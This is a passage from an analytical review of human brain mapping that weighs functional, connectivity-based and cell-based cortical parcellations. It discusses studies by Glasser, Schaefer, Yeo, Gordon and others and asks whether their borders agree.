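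These results show that the shifts are reproducible, but not that they are large. If one border always moved by a single voxel during films, a program could learn to recognise films from it. The significance test has the same limit, and its 1,000 divisions reuse the same 30 sessions, so they are not independent evidence. The Human Connectome Project result has a further weakness because its scans last from about two minutes to more than fourteen. Short scans give noisier parcels, so the program might partly have recognised scan length. Scan length cannot explain the main result, since all of Constable's scans lasted about six minutes.

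Critics have also blamed the method. Because the parcels compete for voxels, a small change in one place could spread and rearrange the whole map. Constable replies that even when researchers hold the borders fixed, connectivity inside the parcels changes reliably enough to identify the task. Salehi examined the algorithm, head movement and task-evoked activity as possible causes, and still concluded that the parcels change with the task. Constable's reply shows that something real changes in the brain, but not that a border has moved, because two halves of a region can become less correlated without either joining a neighbour.

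### Stable networks in the same brains

Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied nine people from the Midnight Scan Club, so the two studies share many of the same scans. Each person had ten sessions, each with a resting scan and four tasks. Gratton and colleagues divided each person's cortex into the same 333 regions and calculated the 55,278 correlations between pairs of regions for each network. They then measured how similar these sets of correlations were across people, tasks and days, pooling five sessions at a time to reduce noise. The average similarities, converted to ordinary correlations, are as follows.

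| Networks compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different people, tasks and sessions | 0.51 |
| Different people, same task | 0.54 |
| Same person, different tasks or sessions | 0.79 |
| Same person and same sessions | 0.81 |
| Same person and same task | 0.87 |

Knowing whose brain it was therefore mattered much more than knowing the task. The task had a moderate effect, about half as large as that of the person, but most of that effect differed from person to person. The part shared by everyone was very small.

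Gratton and colleagues measured the strength of connections between fixed regions, while Salehi and colleagues measured where the borders lie. *Three types of individual variation in brain networks* (Gordon and Nelson, 2021) also treats connection strength as a distinct kind of variation between people. A small change in strength can move a border. Suppose a voxel between two parcels has a correlation of 0.52 with the first and 0.50 with the second at rest, and 0.50 and 0.53 during a film. Its connections have hardly changed, but the program now assigns it to the second parcel. If many voxels near borders are this evenly balanced, the networks can be stable while the map keeps changing.

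However, the measures are not fully independent. If a border moves while researchers keep their regions fixed, the movement looks like a change in connection strength. Salehi and colleagues raise this problem for earlier studies. Some of the task effect that Gratton and colleagues found may therefore come from moving borders. But that effect was moderate, so tasks are unlikely to redraw most of the map.

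An average over many scans can also be stable even when maps of single tasks differ. *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain* (2015) reports a reproducible parcellation of the brain of one person scanned for more than a year. The parcellation matched the places that became active when that person performed tasks. Researchers can use such a map as a person's typical layout and still expect some borders to shift with the task.

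Gratton and colleagues also compared activation maps, which show where the signal rises during a task. These maps depended much more on the task than the networks did. Localizers rely on activation maps, so the choice of tasks matters a great deal when using them.

### Which functions should a map show?

To choose tasks, researchers need a list of functions. The usual list, which includes memory, perception and attention, comes from psychology and everyday language. Price and Friston in 2005, and Poldrack in 2010, argued that researchers need to describe the functions of brain regions differently, because one region can serve many tasks and one task can use different regions.

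*Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* gives examples of one brain region serving different functions and of different patterns of brain activity supporting the same function. When sighted people wore blindfolds and practised braille for five days, their visual cortex began to contribute to touch. In people born blind, the same cortex responds to the grammar of spoken sentences. Native speakers of Chinese and of English performed equally well at simple arithmetic but showed markedly different patterns of brain activity.

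If a "memory region" is also active during perception, it may contain several groups of neurons, or do different things at different times. It may also do one thing that both memory and perception need, in which case the label is wrong. Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Doesn't Think the Way You Think It Does* describes evidence for this last possibility. Elisabeth Murray and others studied the perirhinal cortex, part of the brain's classic memory system, by asking people and monkeys to choose between two images that resembled each other to varying degrees. The region mattered only when the images shared a particular amount of detail. The neurobiologist Steven Wise infers that a cortical region represents a certain combination of information, which memory, perception and attention all use.

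In 2019, Poldrack and colleagues questioned the list using a large set of behavioural data from tests of working memory, learning and self-control. A program grouped the results in ways that cut across these categories. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's brain map. But other researchers told Quanta Magazine that the categories can stay as long as everyone remembers that a region may do more than its name suggests. György Buzsáki, who favours new categories, warned that some of the overlap may be false because different tasks make people move their eyes differently.

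The problem is more serious for some regions than for others. The face area responds mainly to faces, while some frontal and parietal regions respond during almost any demanding task. Saxe and colleagues accept that researchers can reliably locate one of these general regions without treating it as a unit in a theory of the mind.

Revising both the brain map and the list of functions is circular, because each depends on the other. Researchers can still make progress by changing one at a time and checking whether the result better predicts activity in tasks they have not yet used. Constable is less hopeful, because lists of functions derived from data have again produced overlapping regions.

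### Is there a functional counterpart to Brodmann's map?

Constable concludes that no functional equivalent of Brodmann's map exists. He uses "the function of a region" to mean groups of neurons working together. These groups change with the task even though the wiring is fixed, so in his view no single map can show them. He thinks structure and function match closely only at the level of single neurons, and that any coarser map will miss how tasks recruit only some of the neurons in a region.

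Part of Constable's conclusion follows from his definition. If a functional unit is whatever group of neurons is working together at the moment, it will change from moment to moment. Researchers could instead define a unit by its responses across many tasks. Each voxel would have a list of responses to faces, sums, films and so on, and this list would stay the same when the person switched tasks. A map that grouped voxels with similar lists could have fixed borders, and Constable's evidence does not rule it out.

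Constable's evidence about scale is also weaker than it looks. He concludes that a finer map won't solve the problem, because Salehi and colleagues found that parcels still shifted in a map with 5,102 of them. But they made that map by randomly splitting the parcels of a coarser one. Random lines inside a uniform area could shift even if the area's own border were stable, so their movement is weak evidence about that border.

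Other studies have found functional units that persist across tasks. *A language network in the individualized functional connectomes* (2026) identified a language network from connectivity in more than 1,000 people, whatever task they were doing in the scanner. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* offers network maps for more than 9,950 people and maps of how likely each place is to belong to a given network. These maps cover large networks, so they do not show that smaller regions have fixed borders. But they are functional maps, and researchers made them from both task and resting scans.

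Constable accepts that the primary visual area, V1 (Brodmann's area 17), has a clear border in both its cells and its responses. He objects that V1, like other areas, contains several levels of organisation. That is a good reason not to treat all its neurons as alike, but it doesn't make V1's border less stable. Some borders on Brodmann's own map were also unclear, such as the one between areas 4 and 6.

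Constable's claim is therefore a convincing warning against assuming that one set of borders fits every task, especially outside the sensory and motor areas. It is too strong if it means that the cortex has no stable functional regions. Researchers may still be able to build a complete functional map from responses across many tasks, but its borders would depend on which tasks they included.

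## Does dividing the brain by its connections settle the matter?

Researchers can map the brain's connections without first choosing a list of tasks, so they avoid one of the main problems with functional maps. Connections are also likely to matter, because a patch of cortex can work only on the signals that reach it and can influence only the places it sends signals to. In 2002, Passingham and colleagues proposed that every cortical area has a unique set of connections, its "connectivity fingerprint", which largely determines what the area does. If they are right, connections should change at the border between two areas. Researchers have found such borders, and some are convincing. But to map the whole cortex, they still have to decide what makes two sets of connections similar, how many units to look for, and whether a unit can be in several pieces.

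*Connectivity Fingerprints* (Mars, Passingham and Jbabdi, 2018) reviews the evidence for the proposal. In one study, researchers scanned children before and after they learned to read. Afterwards, a patch of the temporal lobe responded more to words than to faces or objects, which it had not done before. The children's brain connections before they could read predicted where this patch would appear. Connections therefore seem to limit what a piece of cortex can come to do, but a change in connections need not mark a border between areas.

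### Two ways to measure connections

In animals, anatomists can measure connections directly by injecting a tracer, a substance that travels along nerve fibres and marks where they lead. In *Parcellating cerebral cortex* (2018), David Van Essen and Matthew Glasser describe tracer measurements in the mouse, where 97 per cent of the possible pathways between the areas examined existed, but their strengths varied by several orders of magnitude. Since nearly every area connects to nearly every other, areas differ mainly in how strongly they connect to each of the others.

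In living people, researchers rely on two indirect measures. The first is fibre tracing, which uses a scan of how water moves in the brain. Water spreads more easily along a bundle of nerve fibres than across it, so a program can estimate the direction of the fibres in each voxel and follow them from one voxel to the next. Tracing is difficult where bundles mix, branch or bend sharply, and the folds of the cortex bias the results. The method also doesn't show which way signals travel along a fibre. Because of these problems, Van Essen and Glasser left fibre tracing out of their map of 180 areas in each hemisphere.

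The other measure, functional connectivity, is the correlation between activity in different places in the brain. Activity in two places can correlate because a third sends signals to both, or because the person moved. Drowsiness also strongly affects the measure. A map based on functional connectivity therefore may not match one based on fibre tracing.

### From connections to a map

Whichever measure they use, researchers begin by choosing the locations they want to map and a set of targets elsewhere in the brain. They measure the connection from each location to each target. Each location's list of measurements is its connectivity profile. They then calculate how similar the profiles are.

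Clustering is one way to turn these similarities into a map. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and a program assigns each location to a group at random. It then reassigns locations until the profiles within each group are as alike as it can make them. The program may ignore where the locations are, so it can put two distant ones in the same group.

Alternatively, a program can compare the connectivity profiles of neighbouring locations across the cortical surface and mark a border where they change sharply. The test for borders in stained tissue works the same way, but with density profiles. In an early test described by Mars and colleagues, researchers compared the profile of one place in the parietal lobe with those of increasingly distant places. The similarity dropped suddenly at one point instead of declining steadily, which suggested a border.

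Clustering and border detection can give different results from the same data. Border detection can miss a gradual change, as it can in stained tissue, but a clustering program set to produce two groups will always divide the data somewhere.

### An early success

In *Changes in connectivity profiles define functionally distinct regions* (2004), Johansen-Berg, Behrens and colleagues used fibre tracing to separate the supplementary motor area (SMA) from the pre-SMA, which lies in front of it on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Both belong to Brodmann's area 6. The two areas differ in their cells, connections and responses in macaques, but no fold marks the border between them in humans.

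The researchers scanned nine people. A program traced fibres from each voxel in this part of the frontal lobe and recorded which places in the rest of the brain they probably reached. The researchers correlated each voxel's connection profile with every other's and put the results in a table. A second program reordered the rows and columns to place similar profiles together, so that any groups would appear as blocks along the diagonal. The researchers picked out the blocks by eye, found two or three in each person, and left unclear voxels unassigned. Although the program had sorted the voxels only by their connections, the groups formed separate regions arranged from back to front. The border lay close to where anatomists expected it.

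To test the result, the same people tapped their fingers, which activates the SMA, and counted backwards in threes, which activates the pre-SMA. The researchers took the voxels that responded to either task and divided them again by their connections. The person who picked out the groups did not know which voxels had responded to which task. In all nine people, the rear group was closer to the tapping activity and the front group was closer to the counting activity. The centre of the rear group was typically 2.2 millimetres from the centre of the tapping activity and 8.0 from that of the counting activity. For the front group, the distances were 9.1 millimetres for tapping and 3.1 for counting.

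This is good evidence that connections and function change together here, because the researchers measured the two separately and compared them within the same brains. It is weaker evidence about the border's exact position. Suppose the active voxels form a strip 20 millimetres long, with tapping in the back half and counting in the front half. Cutting the strip 4 millimetres too far forward moves the centre of each piece by only 2 millimetres, so the centres can match well even when the border is noticeably off. The researchers also chose a region where they already expected two areas.

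Results for the whole cortex are mixed. Mars and colleagues drew one set of borders from resting functional connectivity and another from activity during tasks, and found that the two sets overlapped strongly. Agreement has been weaker for fibre tracing. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Parcellation of the Cortical Surface* (2020) compared two maps based on fibre bundles with Glasser and colleagues' 360 areas, and found only 40 matching parcels for one map and 54 for the other.

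### What makes two profiles similar?

In *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (2011), Yeo, Krienen and colleagues mapped the whole cortex from resting scans of 1,000 young adults. They correlated the signal at each of 18,715 locations with the signal at each of 1,175 targets spaced about 16 millimetres apart, which gave every location a profile of 1,175 values. A clustering program then grouped the locations by the correlation between their profiles, which depends on the pattern of the values and not on their overall strength.

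An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Four patches of cortex, A to D, connect to two targets with the following strengths.

| Patch | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

If each profile is drawn as an arrow on a graph, A and B point in exactly the same direction, because both connect twice as strongly to the first target as to the second. C and D both connect more strongly to the second target. Grouping by direction therefore puts A with B and C with D.

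Many clustering programs instead use the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows. They minimize the squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances from each profile to the average of its group. If A is grouped with C, their average is (6, 6), and each contributes 8 to the error. If B is grouped with D, their average is (1.5, 1.5), and each contributes 0.5. The total is 17. Grouping A with B and C with D gives 45, and every other division into two groups also gives more than 17, so the program puts A with C and B with D.

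Looking for borders still requires a choice between comparing profiles by direction and by distance. Suppose the patches lie in a row in the order A, B, D, C. Measured by direction, the profile changes only between B and D, so the program would mark one border there. Measured by distance, B and D are only 1.4 apart, while A and B are 6.7 apart, as are D and C. The program would then mark two borders, one between A and B and the other between D and C.

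The numbers in the table do not show which result is right. If B's connections appear weak only because the scanner picks up a poor signal there, their measured strength does not reflect the tissue, and direction is the better measure. Yeo and colleagues had this problem in mind, since their signal was weak in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. A separate measurement of signal quality could show whether poor signal affects a particular patch. But if A's connections really are four times as strong as B's, researchers still have to decide whether that makes A a different kind of unit.

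Earlier steps in the analysis can also make the clusters depend on strength again. Before clustering, Yeo and colleagues set the strongest 10 per cent of each person's correlations to one and the rest to zero. If we do the same to the four patches but set the strongest half of the numbers to one, A and C both become (1, 1) and B and D both become (0, 0), so the difference in direction disappears. The real effect was probably much smaller, because the researchers averaged the ones and zeros over hundreds of people, which turns them into fractions. They report that converting the correlations to ones and zeros improved the clustering and that the exact threshold made little difference.

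### How many units?

A clustering program will produce as many groups as the researcher requests. To choose a number, Yeo and colleagues repeatedly split the 1,175 targets into two random halves, clustered the locations using each half, and checked whether the results agreed. They also ran a version that split the locations instead. A program that has to divide five obvious clumps of points into four groups must merge two of them, and it may merge a different pair each time. Stable results therefore suggest that the number of groups suits the data.

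The stability tests supported both 7 and 17 networks. The researchers used both and wrote that they did not know whether a single correct number exists. They were right to be cautious, because a division can be stable even when the groups aren't real. For example, a long, evenly filled cloud of points has no groups, but a program set to find two will cut it across the middle almost every time.

In *Local-Global Parcellation of the Human Cerebral Cortex from Intrinsic Functional Connectivity MRI*, Schaefer, Kong and colleagues (2018) used resting scans from 1,489 people to make maps of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 parcels, rather than trying to find a single best number. They argue that the brain is organised at many scales. The area that controls movement, for instance, contains a hand region, which contains regions for the wrist and individual fingers. They add that when researchers use a statistical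 test to choose the number of parcels, the result may partly reflect how much data they have. Their map now comes in ten versions, with 100 to 1,000 parcels, according to *Divergence unveils further distinct phenotypic traits of human brain connectomics fingerprint* (2025).

Someone who uses the map still has to pick a version. *Brain Resilience to Targeted Attack of Resting BOLD Networks* (2024) used 400 parcels because neuroscientists estimate that the human cortex has 300 to 400 areas. Schaefer and colleagues trace this estimate to an extrapolation from monkeys, so the number of units here came from evidence other than the connections.

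*A principled framework to assess the information-theoretic fitness of brain functional sub-circuits* (2024) points out that the versions' parcels do not nest perfectly, so the versions differ in more than scale. Measurement error could explain some of this. When Schaefer and colleagues mapped two halves of their volunteers separately, 81 per cent of locations fell in the same parcel on both maps with 400 parcels, but only 69 per cent did with 1,000. Even without error, the method could produce borders that cross, because the best division into 600 parcels need not subdivide the best division into 400.

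### Does a unit have to be in one piece?

Yeo and colleagues let their program group distant places together. The networks in sensory and motor cortex were fairly local, while those elsewhere had pieces in several lobes. In *A Review on MR Based Human Brain Parcellation Methods*, Moghimi, Dang and colleagues (2021) consider continuous regions desirable but also accept scattered ones, which researchers often call networks. A scattered unit can be useful for studying places that act together, but it can't be a cortical area.

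Requiring continuity can change the groups as well as split them. In the row A, B, D, C, the two-group solution by distance puts A with C, although they lie at opposite ends. If each group must be continuous, separating A from the other three and separating C from the other three tie for the lowest error, 33.3. With three groups, there is a single best solution, which keeps B and D together, leaves A and C each alone, and reduces the error to 1.

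Schaefer and colleagues wanted continuous parcels and a method that combined clustering with border detection. Their program searches for the map with the lowest sum of three penalties. The first grows when a parcel contains places whose signals do not rise and fall together. Yeo and colleagues measured similarity differently, by comparing each place's correlations with distant targets. The second penalty applies to every pair of neighbouring locations in different parcels. It shrinks towards zero where the connectivity profile changes sharply, which favours borders where border detection would put them. The third grows when a location is far from the centre of its parcel, which keeps parcels in one piece. It would also make them unnaturally round, so the program gradually reduces its weight.

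Combining clustering with border detection helped in the two areas the researchers examined most closely, areas 3 and 44. The signals of areas 3 and 4 are so strongly correlated that clustering alone ran parcels across the central sulcus, which separates them. Border detection alone followed the edge of area 3 better but put the rear edge of area 44, part of Broca's speech area, too far back. On average, the edge of area 3 in stained tissue was 5.1 millimetres from the nearest parcel border with clustering, 4.7 with border detection, and 3.9 with the combined method. For area 44, the distances were 6.6, 5.8 and 4.2. Across all ten areas tested, however, the combined method was not significantly better than border detection.

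### Areas or parts of areas?

The strongest objections to such maps come from Van Essen and Glasser, who criticise fully automated methods that use one kind of data. Most of these methods look for parcels that are uniform inside, but many real areas are not. Area 3b, for example, contains a map of the body's surface, with separate regions for the hand, foot and face. Its hand region processes touch, while the hand region of area 4 produces movement. The two hand regions still correlate more strongly with each other than the hand and foot regions of area 3b do, because people feel their hands when they move them. A program that groups places by correlation can therefore join parts of different areas and split a single area.

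The same thing happens in the visual cortex, where some automated maps have parcels that span several visual areas but cover only the centre or the edge of the visual field. According to Van Essen and Glasser, the borders of these parcels depend on whether people had their eyes open or closed in the scanner. They add that automated methods can produce many different maps, because the methods have many adjustable settings and may be sensitive to small changes in the data. For their own map, they chose useful borders by hand using several kinds of data, including myelin, cortical thickness, task activity and connectivity. An algorithm then adjusted the borders' exact positions.

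They also suspect that maps with large differences between the hemispheres partly reflect noise or poor alignment of people's brains. The areas on their own map are nearly the same in both hemispheres, and they say they did not impose this. Schaefer and colleagues write instead that the map's makers deliberately ignored borders that appeared on only one side. If so, its symmetry is weaker evidence than it seems. Some functions, including language, do differ between the hemispheres, so a perfectly symmetrical map would not necessarily be more accurate.

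Schaefer and colleagues had already defended divisions within areas in 2017, when their paper first appeared online. Their 400-parcel map splits areas 3 and 4 into what seem to be regions for different parts of the body, and splits the primary visual area by distance from the centre of gaze. They argue that these divisions are biologically meaningful and often more useful than the borders between areas. A researcher whose volunteers press buttons needs to separate the hand region from the tongue region, but may gain little from separating areas 3a and 3b, whose signals are hard to tell apart in a scanner.

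To support this argument, Schaefer and colleagues compared their method with Glasser and colleagues' map. They used the same number of parcels for both, because smaller parcels are automatically more uniform. Their parcels were 7.7 per cent more uniform in connectivity and 0.8 per cent more uniform in their responses to tasks, but Glasser and colleagues' map followed the borders of visual areas better. Van Essen and Glasser reject uniformity as a test, since a correctly drawn area that contains a body map will score badly. They are right if the goal is to find areas, but a researcher who wants to replace thousands of signals with a few hundred averages needs uniform parcels, and Van Essen and Glasser accept that automated maps can be useful for this. Some researchers use both maps. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* (2025) used 400 of Schaefer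 and colleagues' parcels for its analysis and Glasser and colleagues' map to show the borders of areas.

In sensory and motor cortex, the two sides largely agree about the facts. Van Essen and Glasser mark five body regions that run across areas 3a, 3b, 1, 2 and 4, and they call each overlap between a region and an area a "subarea". They treat each area as the main unit because the local circuits and computations are similar throughout it. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that the body regions could be units in their own right. The two sets of borders cross like a grid, and a researcher can draw both and use whichever suits the question.

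Outside sensory and motor cortex, researchers often can't tell which kind of border they have found. Decades of animal research have shown that the hand and foot regions of area 3b belong to one area. Researchers are much less certain about the regions that support language and planning, many of which expanded greatly in human evolution. Schaefer and colleagues therefore question how far an anatomist's judgement can help in these regions, and note that Glasser and colleagues' map lost most of its advantage in areas 44 and 45. Van Essen and Glasser found that connections also change in an orderly way within several language areas. They accept that some of the borders on their own map may separate parts of a single area.

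## Do the different kinds of brain map agree when compared?

Neuroscientists can map the cortex by its cells, functions or connections. If the cortex consists of distinct areas, many of the borders on these maps should fall in the same places. They do in much of the cortex that handles sight, touch and movement, but often don't in the frontal and temporal lobes. Neuroscientists disagree about whether better data will make the borders there match.

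### A map built on agreement

Glasser and colleagues made their map from scans of 210 healthy young adults and tested it on another 210. They measured myelin, cortical thickness, activity during seven tasks, and functional connectivity. For each measurement, a program marked possible borders where the group average changed most steeply. Glasser and Van Essen, both neuroanatomists, then decided which ones to accept.

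The map's makers applied four main criteria, which nearly all the final borders met. Ridges from at least two independent measurements had to overlap. Similar ridges had to appear in roughly the same place in both hemispheres. Ridges caused by faults in the scans did not count. The difference across the border had to be large and statistically significant. The second criterion supports Schaefer and colleagues' view that the map is symmetrical partly because of how its makers chose the borders.

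Earlier studies had described 83 of the 180 areas, and the other 97 were new. In the second group of people, 96 per cent of the borders showed a difference of more than one standard deviation in at least two of the four kinds of data. The researchers also trained a program to recognise each area by its combination of properties, and it detected 96.6 per cent of the areas in the second group.

These results are good evidence that the map describes patterns that recur from person to person. They do not measure how often different properties agree, because the researchers normally accepted a border only where two properties agreed. If myelin alone changed sharply somewhere, the map would usually have no border there. Two of the four kinds of data also come from the same fMRI signal, and Glasser and colleagues suggest that the task data largely duplicate the resting data. The researchers could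 therefore have accepted a border where the tissue showed no visible change.

Some of the map's lines depend on a rule as well as on the data. Glasser and colleagues counted the body zones in motor and touch cortex as subareas, but the data would also have supported counting them as areas. The zones are distinct in both task and resting scans, and myelin in touch cortex also varies with the body map. Glasser and colleagues also think 180 areas is probably too low a count, since some of their areas may contain several smaller ones.

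### Area 55b

Area 55b is a small, elongated area in the frontal lobe, just in front of the motor cortex. It usually lies between two regions involved in eye movements, the frontal eye field above and the premotor eye field below. It has less myelin than its neighbours on three sides. It responds strongly when people listen to stories, and the activity drops sharply all around its edge. Its signal also correlates with that of a language-related area further back in the brain, while the two eye fields correlate with a different area. An earlier map based on stained tissue showed a lightly myelinated area in a similar place.

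In 89 per cent of the first 210 people, area 55b in the left hemisphere had this arrangement. In nine people it lay higher up, and in another twelve the two eye fields joined and split it into two pieces. These unusual arrangements stayed the same when people returned for a second scan, so they were not noise. In the examples that Glasser and colleagues checked, the trained program outlined the area correctly even when it was shifted or split. This is more convincing than the overall detection rate, because a program that had only learned where area 55b usually lies would have failed on these examples.

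The split version is harder to reconcile with the idea that an area is a single patch of similar tissue. Anatomists are also still mapping the cells in this part of the brain. In *Revised cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human premotor cortex identifies seven areas*, Ruland, Sigl and colleagues (2025) re-examined ten postmortem brains with a method that doesn't rely on an observer's eye, and revised the number of areas and the location of the frontal eye fields.

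### Two maps with 180 areas each

A fairer test of agreement is to compare maps that different people made from different evidence. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* (Nieuwenhuys and Glasser, 2024) compares Glasser and colleagues' map with Nieuwenhuys and Broere's reconstruction of the Vogt school's fibre maps. It counts 180 areas in the fibre map, the same number as in Glasser and colleagues' map, although Nieuwenhuys and Broere had given 182.

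Researchers normally compare two maps by placing them on the same digital model of the cortex and measuring how much they overlap. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser could not make a usable digital version of the fibre map, so they looked for matches, or concordances, together by eye. They matched areas mainly by their position relative to neighbouring areas, and sometimes also by how much myelin they had or where they lay relative to folds that vary little between people. They found 61 matches of four types.

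| Type of match | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fibre-map area to one scan-map area | 33 | Area 69 to area 3b |
| One fibre-map area to several scan-map areas | 13 | Area 90 to five areas, mostly in the lower parietal lobe |
| Several fibre-map areas to one scan-map area | 12 | Areas 60 and 61 to area 47m |
| Several fibre-map areas to several scan-map areas | 3 | Fourteen areas to five in the primary auditory cortex |

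Two maps with 180 areas each could have 180 one-to-one matches. These two have 33, so only 18 per cent of the areas on either map have a single partner on the other. When one area matches several, the maps share an outer border, but one of them divides the inside further. When several areas match several others, the maps share only the outer border. In Brodmann's area 19, for example, the scan map has 13 areas and the fibre map has 17, but Nieuwenhuys and Glasser could match only one area on the scan map to a single area on the fibre map.

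Most of the matches are in the frontal and parietal lobes. The maps of the temporal lobe looked so different that Nieuwenhuys and Glasser found only two matches there: the primary auditory cortex and a region that includes the visual motion area MT. Both are unusually rich in myelin, which makes them easy to recognise on either map.

The comparison includes no estimate of how many matches would arise by chance, and each of its authors had helped to make one of the maps. They had also lost confidence in part of the fibre map's frontal lobe, where some areas near the motor cortex were much too wide, and redrew it for the comparison. Relying on an area's neighbours is risky because they can differ between people, as they do for area 55b. The fibre map was based on only three brains, so one unusual brain could have hidden a match or suggested a false one.

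Nieuwenhuys and Glasser think unusual brains could account for many of the missing matches. They say the angle of the slices may also have distorted the borders, and transferring the drawings to a modern brain model may have introduced errors. They hope to produce a canonical map, a single standard for all researchers, and regard the one-to-one matches as serious candidates for it. Their next step would be to compare Glasser and colleagues' map with a modern one based on cells and on receptors, the molecules that receive chemical signals. A border found by different laboratories and methods is more credible than one that appears on a single map, but a canonical map limited to such borders would for now leave most of the temporal lobe blank.

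### Chains of small patches

Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*, found a worse mismatch between maps of function and maps of cells when they mapped each brain separately, using many hours of scans per person, including almost eight hours of resting scans from one woman. Earlier maps had matched reasonably well only in the primary sensory and motor cortex. Like many others, the researchers had blamed the remaining mismatch on scan quality, but if errors caused most of it, better scans should have reduced it.

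Gordon and colleagues picked a point on the cortex and looked for other places whose signals correlated with it. In association cortex, the areas outside primary sensory and motor cortex that combine many kinds of information, these places often formed a series of small patches with other tissue between them. They call such a series a chain. The 27 people studied had an average of about 137 chains each, with three or four patches per chain. An average patch covered 176 square millimetres, about the size of a circle 15 millimetres across. Most chains disappeared when the researchers averaged many brains before looking for them, so a group map such as Glasser and colleagues' could easily leave them out.

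The chains also matched brain activity during tasks. In seven of eight people, connectivity from a face-selective patch in the temporal lobe identified the other face-selective patches better than chance. Chains elsewhere matched responses to objects, places and pain.

Gordon and colleagues then laid the chains over a cell-based map that has 140 areas and covers 77 per cent of the cortex. On average, each area contained 2.5 patches, and 64.5 per cent of a patch lay within a single area. In 79.4 per cent of the chains, every patch was in a different area. Both percentages were significantly higher than when they rotated the cell map to random positions.

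They suggest this is because cells and chains divide up different aspects of the brain's work. The cells in an area are suited to one type of processing, which the area applies to several kinds of information. A chain carries one kind of information, such as faces, through a series of areas that each process it differently. Gordon and colleagues compare this to a factory where two assembly lines share the same machinery, one making plastic toys and the other plastic cutlery.

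The patches in a chain lie on average 39 millimetres apart along the cortical sheet, and cortical areas are typically a few centimetres across, so most chains would reach several areas wherever the borders were. The figure of 79.4 per cent is therefore less impressive than it sounds, although the comparison with rotated maps shows that chains reach several areas more often than expected by chance.

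The cell borders also came from other people's brains, since researchers cannot yet find them in a living person. If a round patch of average size lies just inside the edge of an area, and the map puts that edge 6 millimetres too far in, the map cuts off about 35 per cent of the patch. That would produce the observed overlap of 64.5 per cent. Errors of this size are plausible in association cortex, where people vary a great deal. Better scans improved only the functional maps, so the growing mismatch is good evidence that the earlier functional maps were too coarse, but weaker evidence about exactly where chains and cell borders cross.

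Three patches of one chain lie within area 4 of the motor cortex, between the zones that move the foot, hand and mouth. They make up the somato-cognitive action network, which appears to help plan and coordinate whole-body actions. If every link in a chain does a different type of processing, these patches should lie in different areas. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this chain may be an exception, or that area 4 may contain divisions anatomists have overlooked. Myelin varies within area 4, which gives some support to the second explanation.

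### Recording single neurons

In *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*, Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026) avoided the limits of fMRI by recording directly from 24,248 neurons in awake mice. About half of the recordings came from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Anatomists divide this region into 11 subregions based on its cells.

They began with the neurons' activity when nothing was happening, measuring how often each neuron fired, whether its spikes came in bursts, and whether long gaps between spikes tended to follow other long gaps. A program sorted the neurons into eight types by these measures. The researchers then divided the prefrontal cortex into 42 small pieces, each with about 200 neurons, and grouped pieces that had a similar mix of types. One group matched the infralimbic area, a subregion on the inner surface of the brain. The others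 crossed the borders between subregions or appeared in several separate places.

Responses to tones did not follow the borders either. In another set of recordings, mice turned a wheel left or right to move an image to the centre of a screen. Neurons whose activity depended on the animal's choice were concentrated in a continuous territory that covered parts of several subregions. These neurons were more common in places that ranked higher in a hierarchy based on connections (correlation 0.48).

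Le Merre and colleagues conclude that connections, rather than cell structure, shape activity in the prefrontal cortex. Several measures of activity gave the same result, which is strong evidence that activity patterns cross the borders drawn from cell structure. The evidence that connections explain those patterns is weaker. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation between places, and the hierarchy had no clear relationship with responses to tones or rewards. Because 95 per cent of the cortical neurons came from the deep layers, the maps may miss divisions that are clearer near the surface.

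Findings in mice may not apply to humans, because mouse cortical areas are more densely connected with one another, while primate cortex is more modular. In monkeys, *Encoding of visual stimuli and behavioral goals in distinct anatomical areas* found differences between areas in a lower part of the prefrontal cortex as the animals looked at pictures and videos and either acted on objects or held back. The researchers compared the neurons' responses with an anatomical map, then checked the map by grouping recording sites by function alone. But they had drawn the map using connections as well as cells, so its agreement with function does not show that cells alone would have given the right borders.

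### Should neuroscience do without areas?

Some neuroscientists have concluded that brain areas should no longer be central to their field. Benjamin Hayden made an early version of this argument in *The pernicious danger of cortical brain maps* (2022) and developed it with Sarah Heilbronner and Seng Bum Michael Yoo in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026. Their argument has three main premises.

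According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary, they begin by observing that cell structure, connectivity and responses do not always give the same borders. Hayden had already argued that connections matter more than cells, because a neuron's response is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, but admitted that too little is known about connections to draw good maps from them.

The premise is well supported for association cortex, but borders that don't match can still be related. *The architecture of the human default mode network* (Paquola, Garber and colleagues, 2025) examines a network spread over the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes that researchers usually define by its function. The network contains five of the six main types of cortex that anatomists distinguish by their layers, so its outline does not follow cell structure. Within the network, however, cell structure is still related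 to connections, since places with more distinct layers communicated more efficiently with the rest of the cortex along nerve fibres, with a correlation of 0.60.

Their next premise is that areas are only one of several equally important kinds of organisation. Others include gradual changes across the whole cortex, widespread networks, layers, small columns of cells, and patches. Few defenders of areas would deny that these exist, and Glasser and colleagues describe their own map as showing one of many important levels. The disagreement is over whether all these kinds are equally important, and nobody has proposed a common measure of importance that could settle it.

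Finally, Hayden, Heilbronner and Yoo argue that brain areas correspond to cognitive functions less closely than most neuroscientists suppose, because many functions are spread widely through the brain. Recordings by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of 12 laboratories, support this view. MIT's *A comprehensive cellular-resolution map of brain activity* reports that the group recorded from more than half a million neurons in 279 areas of the mouse brain and found widespread activity related to decisions and rewards.

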